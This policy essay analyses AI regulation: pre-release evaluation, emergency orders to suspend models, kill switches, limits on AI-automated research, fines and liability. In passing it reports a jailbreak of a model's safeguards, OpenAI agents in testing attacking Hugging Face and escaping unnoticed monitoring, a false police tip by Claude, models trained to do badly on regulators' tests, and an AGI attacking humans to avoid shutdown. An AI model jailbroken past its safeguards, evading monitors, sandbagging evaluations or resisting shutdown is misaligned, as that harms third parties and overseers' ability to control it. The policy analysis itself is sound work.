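Governments have also shown that they can do this work. AISI built Zero Energy, for example. In May, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to its parent agency (quoted in *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint*, 2026). Developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards so it could see what the models were capable of. Unlike most private verifiers, government evaluators can also use classified intelligence about attackers.

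Private verifiers would face the same shortage, because they would need to hire the same experts. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few developers, having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry from scratch. This seems right for the largest developers but less convincing for California, where AB 1's lower thresholds would cover more companies and the state would compete with CAISI for staff. Singer and colleagues already think the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. California could start by embedding evaluators at the few developers with the most capable models, and assign private auditors to the others until it has hired enough people.

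## Giving government the power to hold back or stop a model

An evaluator who finds that a model could help someone start an epidemic can't stop the company from releasing it. That takes legal authority, and the bills before Congress differ on which officials should have it, how much evidence they need, and whether the model can stay in use while they decide.

### What Washington can already do

A June 2026 executive order provides for federal review of advanced AI models. But a president can't make a private company wait for permission unless a statute grants that power, and Congress has passed no such statute for AI. A developer could legally release its model before the review is finished.

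In practice the review seems to work much like approval. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act, Sen. Schiff's licensing bill, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Companies likely cooperate partly because the government has other ways to hurt them.

The government used one of these powers in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the government learned Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Without them, the model would find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

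The government can therefore already take a leading model offline, but only crudely. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a danger that could just as well come from an American attacker. An informal approval also has no statutory deadline, standard or right of appeal. People who distrust AI companies and people who distrust the administration both have reason to prefer written rules.

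### Licenses, blocks and orders

The main proposals differ most in what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | If nobody decides | Error it risks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Regulator, before release | Model stays unreleased | Stopping a safe model |
| SAFE AI draft | Commerce Secretary, using government standards and tests | Depends on the rules | Depends on the standards |
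| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Model stays available | Releasing a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Model stays available | Releasing a dangerous model, more so than FRONTIER |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, in an emergency | Model stays available | Releasing a dangerous model |

A license in effect requires the developer to prove that its model is safe enough. Officials have a reason to be slow, because they will face angry hearings if they approve a model that later contributes to a disaster, while hardly anyone will notice if a useful model arrives six months late. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review most new drugs in about ten months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 in November, so a ten-month review begun in April would have ended after the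 newer model was released.

A license required only for release also doesn't cover what companies do with models internally. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, and under such a law OpenAI could have run the same test without a license. The SAFE AI draft handles this better because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as release. The Secretary could then block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. How often that happened would depend on safety standards the government has not yet written.

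Senate negotiators are discussing a similar power to block models. According to Stan, a company could challenge a block in federal court, and the negotiators have not settled how much power the government would have. Sen. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, says they are about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A power limited to those threats would not cover a model that is dangerous because it can hack.

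### One model under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of FRONTIER lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill does not require models to be licensed. Suppose the bill is in force and the hypothetical company with $90 billion in revenue has been selling a model for two months. Its licensed verifier discovers a jailbreak that defeats the model's biology safeguards. Once jailbroken, the model helps trained biologists work out why their attempts to build a virus have failed. On day 0, the verifier concludes that the risk is imminent.

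The verifier has until day 3 to refer the matter to the Secretary, who must consider an order but need not issue one. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no deadline for the Secretary's decision, which is strange because the verifier has only 72 hours. Suppose the Secretary's staff reproduce the jailbreak by day 6. The Secretary must then notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer adds a new filter, and the staff get past it the next day.

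On day 8, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The order can restrict development, release or internal use, so it could block questions about virology without taking down the whole model. The Secretary must explain the basis for the order and tell the developer what would get it lifted. The order expires after 45 days, on day 53.

To continue the restrictions, the Secretary needs a written finding and a final order, which would last until day 143. A renewal requires a new finding and, if it also lasts 90 days, would extend the restrictions to day 233. The summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals, but the Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets its conditions or the risk passes. Congress receives a copy of every order.

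Meanwhile, the developer can seek an expedited administrative hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. If the developer loses, it can go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the D.C. Circuit. This could take months, as Anthropic waited about seven for the D.C. Circuit's ruling on its supply chain label. At that pace, the provisional order and the first final order would both expire before the appeal ended. A court can suspend an order while it considers the case, but the hearing is the developer's best chance of a quick correction. The bill should therefore require the hearing within a fixed time, such as ten days.

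The bill also needs a clearer definition of "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable chance of harm rather than the harm. A Secretary could argue that any model that poses such a risk today poses a "present" one, even if nobody is close to using it for an attack. Companies will assume that the harm has to be near. Congress should choose between these readings before a court has to do so in an emergency.

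### The same facts under Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would require evaluators to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under FRONTIER. To have the model restricted, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case, separate from the evaluator's.

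Suppose the department's lawyers file on day 13 and the judge rules on day 34.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier concludes that the risk is imminent | Evaluator concludes that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Deadline for referral to the Secretary | Deadline for report to Commerce |
| 8 | Provisional order restricts the model | Model still on sale |
| 13 | Restrictions continue | Commerce petitions the court |
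| 34 | Restrictions continue | Judge grants or refuses an order |
| 53 | Final order needed | Depends on the judge's ruling |
| 143 | Renewal needs a fresh finding | Depends on the judge's ruling |

Under Anthropic's draft, people could use the jailbreak for 26 days longer. A judge might act sooner if the procedure allowed a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes issue within a day or two. But the department would still have to persuade the judge.

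The final result could differ too, because the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

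Suppose the evidence is weaker because the jailbreak works only once in 40 attempts and virologists disagree about how useful the model's advice is. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could still issue a provisional order while the experts kept working. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to weigh the disputed danger against losses that millions of users would certainly suffer, and might well refuse.

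Suppose the verifier is wrong because the model's advice contains a mistake that would ruin every experiment. Users might lose the model for weeks under FRONTIER before a hearing corrected the verifier's error, but they would probably never lose it under Anthropic's draft.

Anthropic's draft also bars other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. FRONTIER makes section 8 the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but this limit does not bind the states. California could still use the emergency orders proposed in AB 1. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release.

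Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. An administration could use an emergency order to punish a company, much as one court found the government had done with the supply chain label. But requiring a judge's approval before any restriction would slow the government down when delay is most dangerous. A better compromise would let the Secretary restrict a model immediately for about ten days and require a court order for anything longer.

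Hashim prefers FRONTIER overall but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### How much proof to require

A temporary suspension costs little compared with a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a model provides $50 billion of benefits a year but might contribute to an epidemic whose loss of life is valued at $1.3 trillion. A 45-day suspension would forgo benefits of about $50 billion × 45/365, or $6.2 billion. It is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the epidemic by more than $6.2 billion / $1.3 trillion, or about 0.5 percentage points.

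If the final order also runs its full 90 days, the total cost rises to about $18.5 billion and the break-even point to 1.4 percentage points. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for longer orders, as FRONTIER does by requiring a written finding for the second stage.

The standard of proof in civil courts is usually whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could almost never stop a model, even one with a 10 percent chance of causing an epidemic. The standard should instead apply to facts about the model, such as whether a jailbreak works and whether the model's advice would help a trained biologist. The law could then specify how serious a risk those facts must show.

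FRONTIER requires the Secretary to justify an order, but the sponsors' summary does not say how convincing the evidence must be. Courts tend to defer to an agency's findings of fact, so an order might be easier to defend on appeal than the burden of proof suggests. Anthropic's draft rules out that deference. Congress could require the Secretary to prove the main facts by a preponderance of the evidence at the hearing, but allow a provisional order on reasonable suspicion.

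The calculation leaves out some of the harm a suspension can do. Security teams would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and companies might share less with verifiers if they expected frequent false alarms. The calculation also assumes officials act in good faith. Still, a company can restore a wrongly suspended model within hours of winning its case, but nobody can undo an epidemic. That is a reason to accept more wrongful suspensions than wrongful releases, provided the suspensions are short.

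### Making sure a model can be stopped

An order to slow or stop a model is of little use if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover.

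A company can usually stop a model that runs on its own servers by no longer answering requests, but stopping it selectively is much harder. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. If it had been able to disable only the dangerous ability, a hospital using Fable 5 to summarize records could have kept using it. The rules should therefore require companies to be able to restrict a model by user, region and type of task. Officials would also be less reluctant to order suspensions if they disrupted fewer people.

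A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert about the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face had already stopped it, so requiring a kill switch without better monitoring would have made little difference.

Congress would also have to reconcile the Kill Switch Act with FRONTIER, which makes the Commerce Secretary's orders the only federal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Two departments with the same power could contradict each other, or each wait for the other to act. Commerce seems the better choice, since it already tests models through CAISI. The duty to build a working switch could then become part of FRONTIER.

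### Why some lawmakers want to limit the pace

Orders to stop a model depend on officials noticing a danger and responding before the next model arrives. This becomes harder if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the increase is large.

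The effect on the speed of research depends heavily on how much of the work is left to people. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would take 74 percent as long, so it would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent instantly, research would be 10 times as fast. A steady rise in AI's share of the work can therefore speed up research only slightly at first and much more later.

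Research that fast would overwhelm the other safeguards. For example, FRONTIER's verifiers only have to report every six months. At ten times today's speed, a developer would make five years of progress between reports. It might also use a model with an undetected flaw to build the next one.

A pacing rule tries to prevent this by limiting how fast capabilities grow or the inputs that drive their growth. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the first bill to address the problem directly. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limits on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

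Limits on capabilities address the danger most directly, but capabilities are hard to measure. A company could split one big improvement into several releases, or train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests. Computing power is easier to measure, but better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. A regulator would probably need to limit inputs such as computing power and use capability tests to check that the limits were working.

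The draft's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the pacing rules would begin around December 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would have no embedded evaluators or binding standards to help decide when. Congress should at least require companies to start reporting within a few months how they use AI in their own research, since a regulator will need that information to set sensible limits.

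### California's proposed speed limit

On December 7, State Sen. Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The most detailed analysis so far is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but list many ways around it.

The bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Starting April 1, 2027, it would cap the percentage of their computing power that these developers could use for frontier research. It would also impose a delay each time a developer finishes training or updating a large model. During the delay, the developer could sell the model, test it and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to automate AI research. The bill leaves both the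 percentage and the length of the delay blank.

A cap on the percentage of computing power that a company can use for research would delay the growth of its research computing by a fixed time, but not stop it. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its computing power for research and the cap is 40 percent. Its research computing would immediately fall by a third. If its total computing power doubles every year, its research computing would return to the old level after log₂(60/40) years, or about seven months. It would then grow as fast as before, but stay about seven months behind where it would have been without the cap.

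It also gives companies an odd incentive to use more computing power to serve customers, because doing so could increase their research allowance. A big chatbot business could then do more research than a laboratory with few customers. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon doubts fractional caps but supports other parts of the bill.

The delay is better suited to a period when AI does most of the research. If a company trained a new model every four months and had to wait three months to use each one for research, it would do most of its research with the previous model. Amodei has proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposal, that Anthropic already has a 14-day delay of this kind internally. Two weeks allows some extra testing but is probably too short for a thorough outside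 evaluation.

From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. These steps should discourage arbitrary limits, but they will also slow the office down.

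Lifland and colleagues worry most that both the cap and the delay exempt models trained with less than 10^25 operations. They think new small models can probably already outperform the older large models that companies would have to use during a delay of several months. Companies could therefore do their research with small models and barely slow down. Removing this exemption for models used in AI research would be the most useful amendment.

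Compliance would also be hard to check. Companies would report their computing use every month, but independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them. Each company could also choose how to count its operations. Start-ups could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without delay, and their results might reach the developer.

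The start date is also optimistic. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house vote to make them urgent. Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, one of them as early as May. If they are right, even April may be too late. They think the bill might, quite optimistically, gain about a year.

### Objections to pacing rules

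The simplest objection to a pacing rule is that these forecasts may be wrong. AI research also depends on chips, electricity and experiments that take time to run, so faster ideas may not produce faster progress. If so, a limit would delay useful medicines and security tools to prevent an acceleration that wasn't coming. Anthropic's 26 percent doesn't settle this, because it measures how much work Claude leads, not how much faster the company's models improve. A law could allow for this uncertainty by applying strict limits only after measured progress passes a set speed.

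Another objection is that officials are poorly equipped to make the technical decisions the law would require of them. A badly chosen cap could hold back useful research, and a powerful company could lobby for a formula that suits its own mix of chips and customers. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear of clumsy or overly aggressive enforcement. He now thinks the danger of waiting is greater. He also rejects the idea that the restrictions would favor the leading companies, since they apply only to those companies.

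Opponents also warn that a limit on American companies would let China catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and weaker methods to steal. That is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it would not hold if they took the lead. A domestic limit is therefore safer if it is temporary or if other countries agree to similar ones.

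A separate package of California bills, introduced on the same day as SB 27, would go further by imposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requiring emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium would be easier to understand than a percentage cap, but not necessarily easier to enforce. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the state would have to decide which uses count as self-improvement and which are ordinary programming. SB 27's delay raises the same problem, but a company that misjudged the boundary would have to wait a few months instead of stopping the work entirely.

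## Setting penalties and liability

A developer under pressure from a rival may break a pacing rule or ignore an emergency order if doing so is profitable. Suppose the breach is worth *G* to the developer, regulators have a chance *p* of catching it, and the fine is *F*. On financial grounds alone, the fine deters the developer only if *p* × *F* > *G*. If regulators catch one breach in four, the fine must be more than four times the gain.

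Companies also care about their reputations, and most executives would rather obey the law, so many will comply even when the gain from cheating exceeds the expected fine. But comparing the two shows how much a fine adds to deterrence when those other motives are weak.

### One breach under four fines

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue skips a safeguard it promised in its framework to release a model 30 days early. The company takes in about $410 million in 30 days, so if the early release adds a tenth of that, the gain is roughly $40 million.

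| Rule | Highest fine for 30 days | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, daily fine | $30 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of turnover | $150 million | Above 27 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | Above 13 percent |

The EU caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe, while the American fines would not increase with revenue.

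Penalties of $40 million might not deter a company from defying an emergency order, because defying it could be worth far more. If the suspended model brought in most of the company's revenue, a month of forbidden sales might be worth over $300 million. That is a good reason to make willful violations of an order a crime, as the FRONTIER Act does, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. For ordinary breaches, Congress could let courts take away whatever the company gained and add a fine.

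### Counting violations and catching them

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It has no daily rate, so a company that has broken the rule pays nothing extra for continuing. Skipping a safeguard would be one violation, and publicly claiming to have applied it would probably be another, so the total might reach $2 million.

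A daily fine gives a company a reason to end a violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. But Congress still needs to say when a violation ends. A false statement on a website might count once, or every day until the company corrects it. State attorneys general who opt in can also enforce the fine, so the bill should specify whether several of them can collect for the same violation.

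The chance of detecting a breach also differs between the laws. SB 53 requires no audits, so the state has to learn of a breach from published documents, an incident or a whistleblower. The FRONTIER Act's audits and verifiers should raise the chance of detection considerably, as should the European Commission's power to test models itself. Breaches of an emergency order should be the easiest to detect, because officials are already watching the model and can check whether it is still on sale. They would have more trouble telling whether the company was using it internally.

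SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but it fines only large ones for failing to do so. The hypothetical laboratory that spent $3 billion and earned almost nothing could leave an incident unreported without risking a fine under SB 53.

California might still pursue the laboratory under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. The maximum penalty is normally $2,500 per violation, so the total depends mostly on the number of violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A company that misled millions of users about its safeguards could face much larger penalties than it would under SB 53.

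### Negligence and strict liability

Fines go to the government, so victims need their own legal claims to get compensation. The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on such claims. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But courts have set few precedents on how careful an AI developer has to be, or on how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who gave the model its instructions.

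Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused the harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer could isolate a hacking test from the internet for $2 million. Without isolation, the test has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million in damage to outsiders. Isolation would cost less than the expected loss of $5 million, so skipping it is negligent. If the chance is only 1 percent, the expected loss is $1 million, so the developer can reasonably skip the isolation, and outsiders bear any damage that results.

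Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims don't have to prove which precautions were available, which would be hard when the developer holds all the records. The developer also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, and to cancel an experiment that stays dangerous however carefully it is run. But developers may abandon useful work because they would pay for all the harm and receive only some of the benefit.

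Strict liability seems right for tests of unreleased models, because the developer controls the whole experiment and the people at risk have no part in it. Negligence suits misuse by customers better, since a criminal who deceives a careful developer deserves most of the blame.

Product liability falls somewhere between the two. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A plaintiff can prove that a design was defective by showing that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a filter that a competitor already used.

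The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. This could compensate existing victims, but it can't deter conduct that has already happened. Foreign developers would also have to name a US agent to receive lawsuits before offering their systems in the United States. Product liability is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, though, because OpenAI had not put the models on the market.

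### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed giving the Commerce Secretary power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They called this obligation a "duty of care". The term comes from negligence law, but here the Secretary could enforce the duty before anyone got hurt.

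This would fix a weakness of laws that hold developers to their own frameworks. A company that promised only "appropriate evaluations where warranted" could still fail the duty if its evaluations were careless. An earlier draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would have given both developers and the businesses that deploy AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). Congress would also have to decide whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could act.

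Deciding what counts as reasonable care is difficult. Courts often look at what other companies do, but a handful of competing developers may all do too little. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most of their competitors had none either, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt precautions.

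In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI went beyond a general duty and asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. Specific standards would be easier to enforce than a general duty and would give companies more certainty, but they would go out of date sooner. A general duty could cover dangers that the standards missed, so Congress should probably enact both.

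### Paying for what a model does unprompted

The SAFE AI draft would impose liability for a model's unintended actions, which would help third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI. If that liability applied regardless of how careful OpenAI had been, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents had caused its losses.

Lawyers would argue over the word "unintended." One might say, for example, that Claude's false police tip was a foolish result of an intended test. The clause should cover any action that the developer did not specifically authorize. The clause also wouldn't help the victims of a criminal who told a model to hack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. Those victims would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

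In October, Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help because, in ordinary negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses, such as lost sales, if the victim suffered no injury or property damage. If an AI agent took down a company's website for a week, the company might therefore recover very little. A liability bill for AI should list the losses it covers, including the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data.

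A bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further, making both developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Executives who would treat a fine as a business expense may take a possible prison sentence more seriously. But criminal punishment without intent or serious carelessness would be unfair to an engineer who took every sensible precaution, and could discourage people from working on safety tests. Congress should limit criminal liability to people who knew of a serious danger and disregarded it.

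These proposals may do better in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Proving what caused the harm

Causation was fairly easy to establish after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. It is harder to establish when people misuse AI. Suppose a terrorist group consults three chatbots from different developers, a textbook and a former colleague while making a weapon. A victim normally has to show that the attack would not have happened without a particular developer's carelessness, and each developer can argue that the group would have made the weapon without its chatbot.

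A court might also decide that the terrorists' own choice broke the causal link between the developer and the harm. The victim's best reply is that the developer foresaw the crime, and its safety framework is good evidence of this if it covers biological weapons. Unfortunately, this gives lawyers another reason to advise developers to keep their frameworks vague.

A law could reduce these problems by letting courts presume that a model contributed to the harm if its developer loses or withholds the relevant logs. The developer could then try to show otherwise. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026, includes a presumption of this kind. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it.

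### Losses larger than the company

Liability also fails to deter when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a start-up is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing the epidemic from the earlier example, in which the loss of life was valued at $1.3 trillion. The expected harm is $13 billion, but the start-up can lose no more than the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would prevent all $13 billion of expected harm.

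The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages to smaller cases to make up the difference. If a careless test caused $5 million in damage but also ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of the $1.3 trillion epidemic, the developer would owe an extra $130 million. This would charge companies for risks while they could still pay. But a jury would have no reliable way to tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in a million risk. The Supreme Court has also said punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would limit them to about $45 million here.

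Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims received something. Insurers can also require precautions and charge careless companies more, as they do for buildings without sprinklers. But they must be able to judge the risk to do this, and they have almost no history of AI catastrophes to learn from. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful.

Companies may also be unable to buy enough insurance. Anthropic told investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each US nuclear plant, and after a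 larger accident they all contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps their total liability.

An insurance pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety, which they mostly lack today. But if five companies contributed $10 billion each, the pool would cover less than 4 percent of a $1.3 trillion loss. Insurance is therefore most useful for cyberattacks and other damage in the millions or low billions of dollars, while the power to stop the model matters much more for an epidemic.

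### Immunity for following the rules

A safe harbor protects companies from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. The RISE Act of 2025, for example, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor makes an error using their AI. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, it would not protect a developer that committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented its product. Holding the doctor responsible makes some sense because the doctor has training and can check the AI's answer, but a stranger whose computers an AI agent attacks has no chance to check what the agent does.

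A safe harbor could reward frontier developers that adopt good safety practices early, but it could also do harm if the standard were weak. A company that could earn immunity by following a framework it wrote itself would have an incentive to write an undemanding one. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more study of how to combine approaches to liability to protect the public while still encouraging responsible innovation.

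One sensible approach would be to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed a government-approved standard and an independent verifier confirmed this. A victim could overcome this presumption by showing that the developer knew, or should have known, about a danger the standard did not address. Developers would gain some legal certainty but could not safely ignore their own test results.

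### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Without waiting for a new liability law, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

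The nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs ask for a court order but not for damages. They argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, citing past incidents and the danger of future harm (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

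Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they can show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to sue.

The order they want is a bigger obstacle. A judge with no technical staff would have to define a "new" model, supervise five of the world's largest AI developers, and weigh the loss of useful products against a danger that experts dispute. Courts usually prefer narrower orders. A judge might, for instance, forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests on any system that can reach the internet.

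The suit could also leave the public less informed, because executives will stop warning about AI if courts treat their warnings as admissions.

State governments have asked for somewhat narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the motion is still pending but OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, though OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to pause. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking fines and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

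California's suit looks stronger than the nonprofits' because it concerns one company and specific events. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it monitored them. A court can decide whether those things happened without predicting the future of AI.

### A law for AGIs themselves

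All these lawsuits depend on finding a person or company to hold responsible. If an AGI caused a catastrophe on its own, a law against human misuse would have no offender to punish, and Salib and Goldstein think threats would not deter the AGI itself.

They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the AGI's payoff first and the humans' second.

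| | Humans leave the AGI alone | Humans try to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| AGI stays peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AGI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans leave the AGI alone, it gets 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If they try to shut it down, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. It therefore attacks in either case. The humans reason the same way, so both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

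Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AGI a right not to be shut down would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it. They propose instead that AGIs be allowed to make contracts, own property and bring certain basic lawsuits. For example, an AGI might supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own goals. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that nobody could take its earnings by threats. Salib and Goldstein do not think it would need political rights.

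Suppose future trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for both sides. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4, so neither side wants to attack first. The AGI would also have something to lose, so the law could use fines to deter it from buying weapons or redesigning its own mind.

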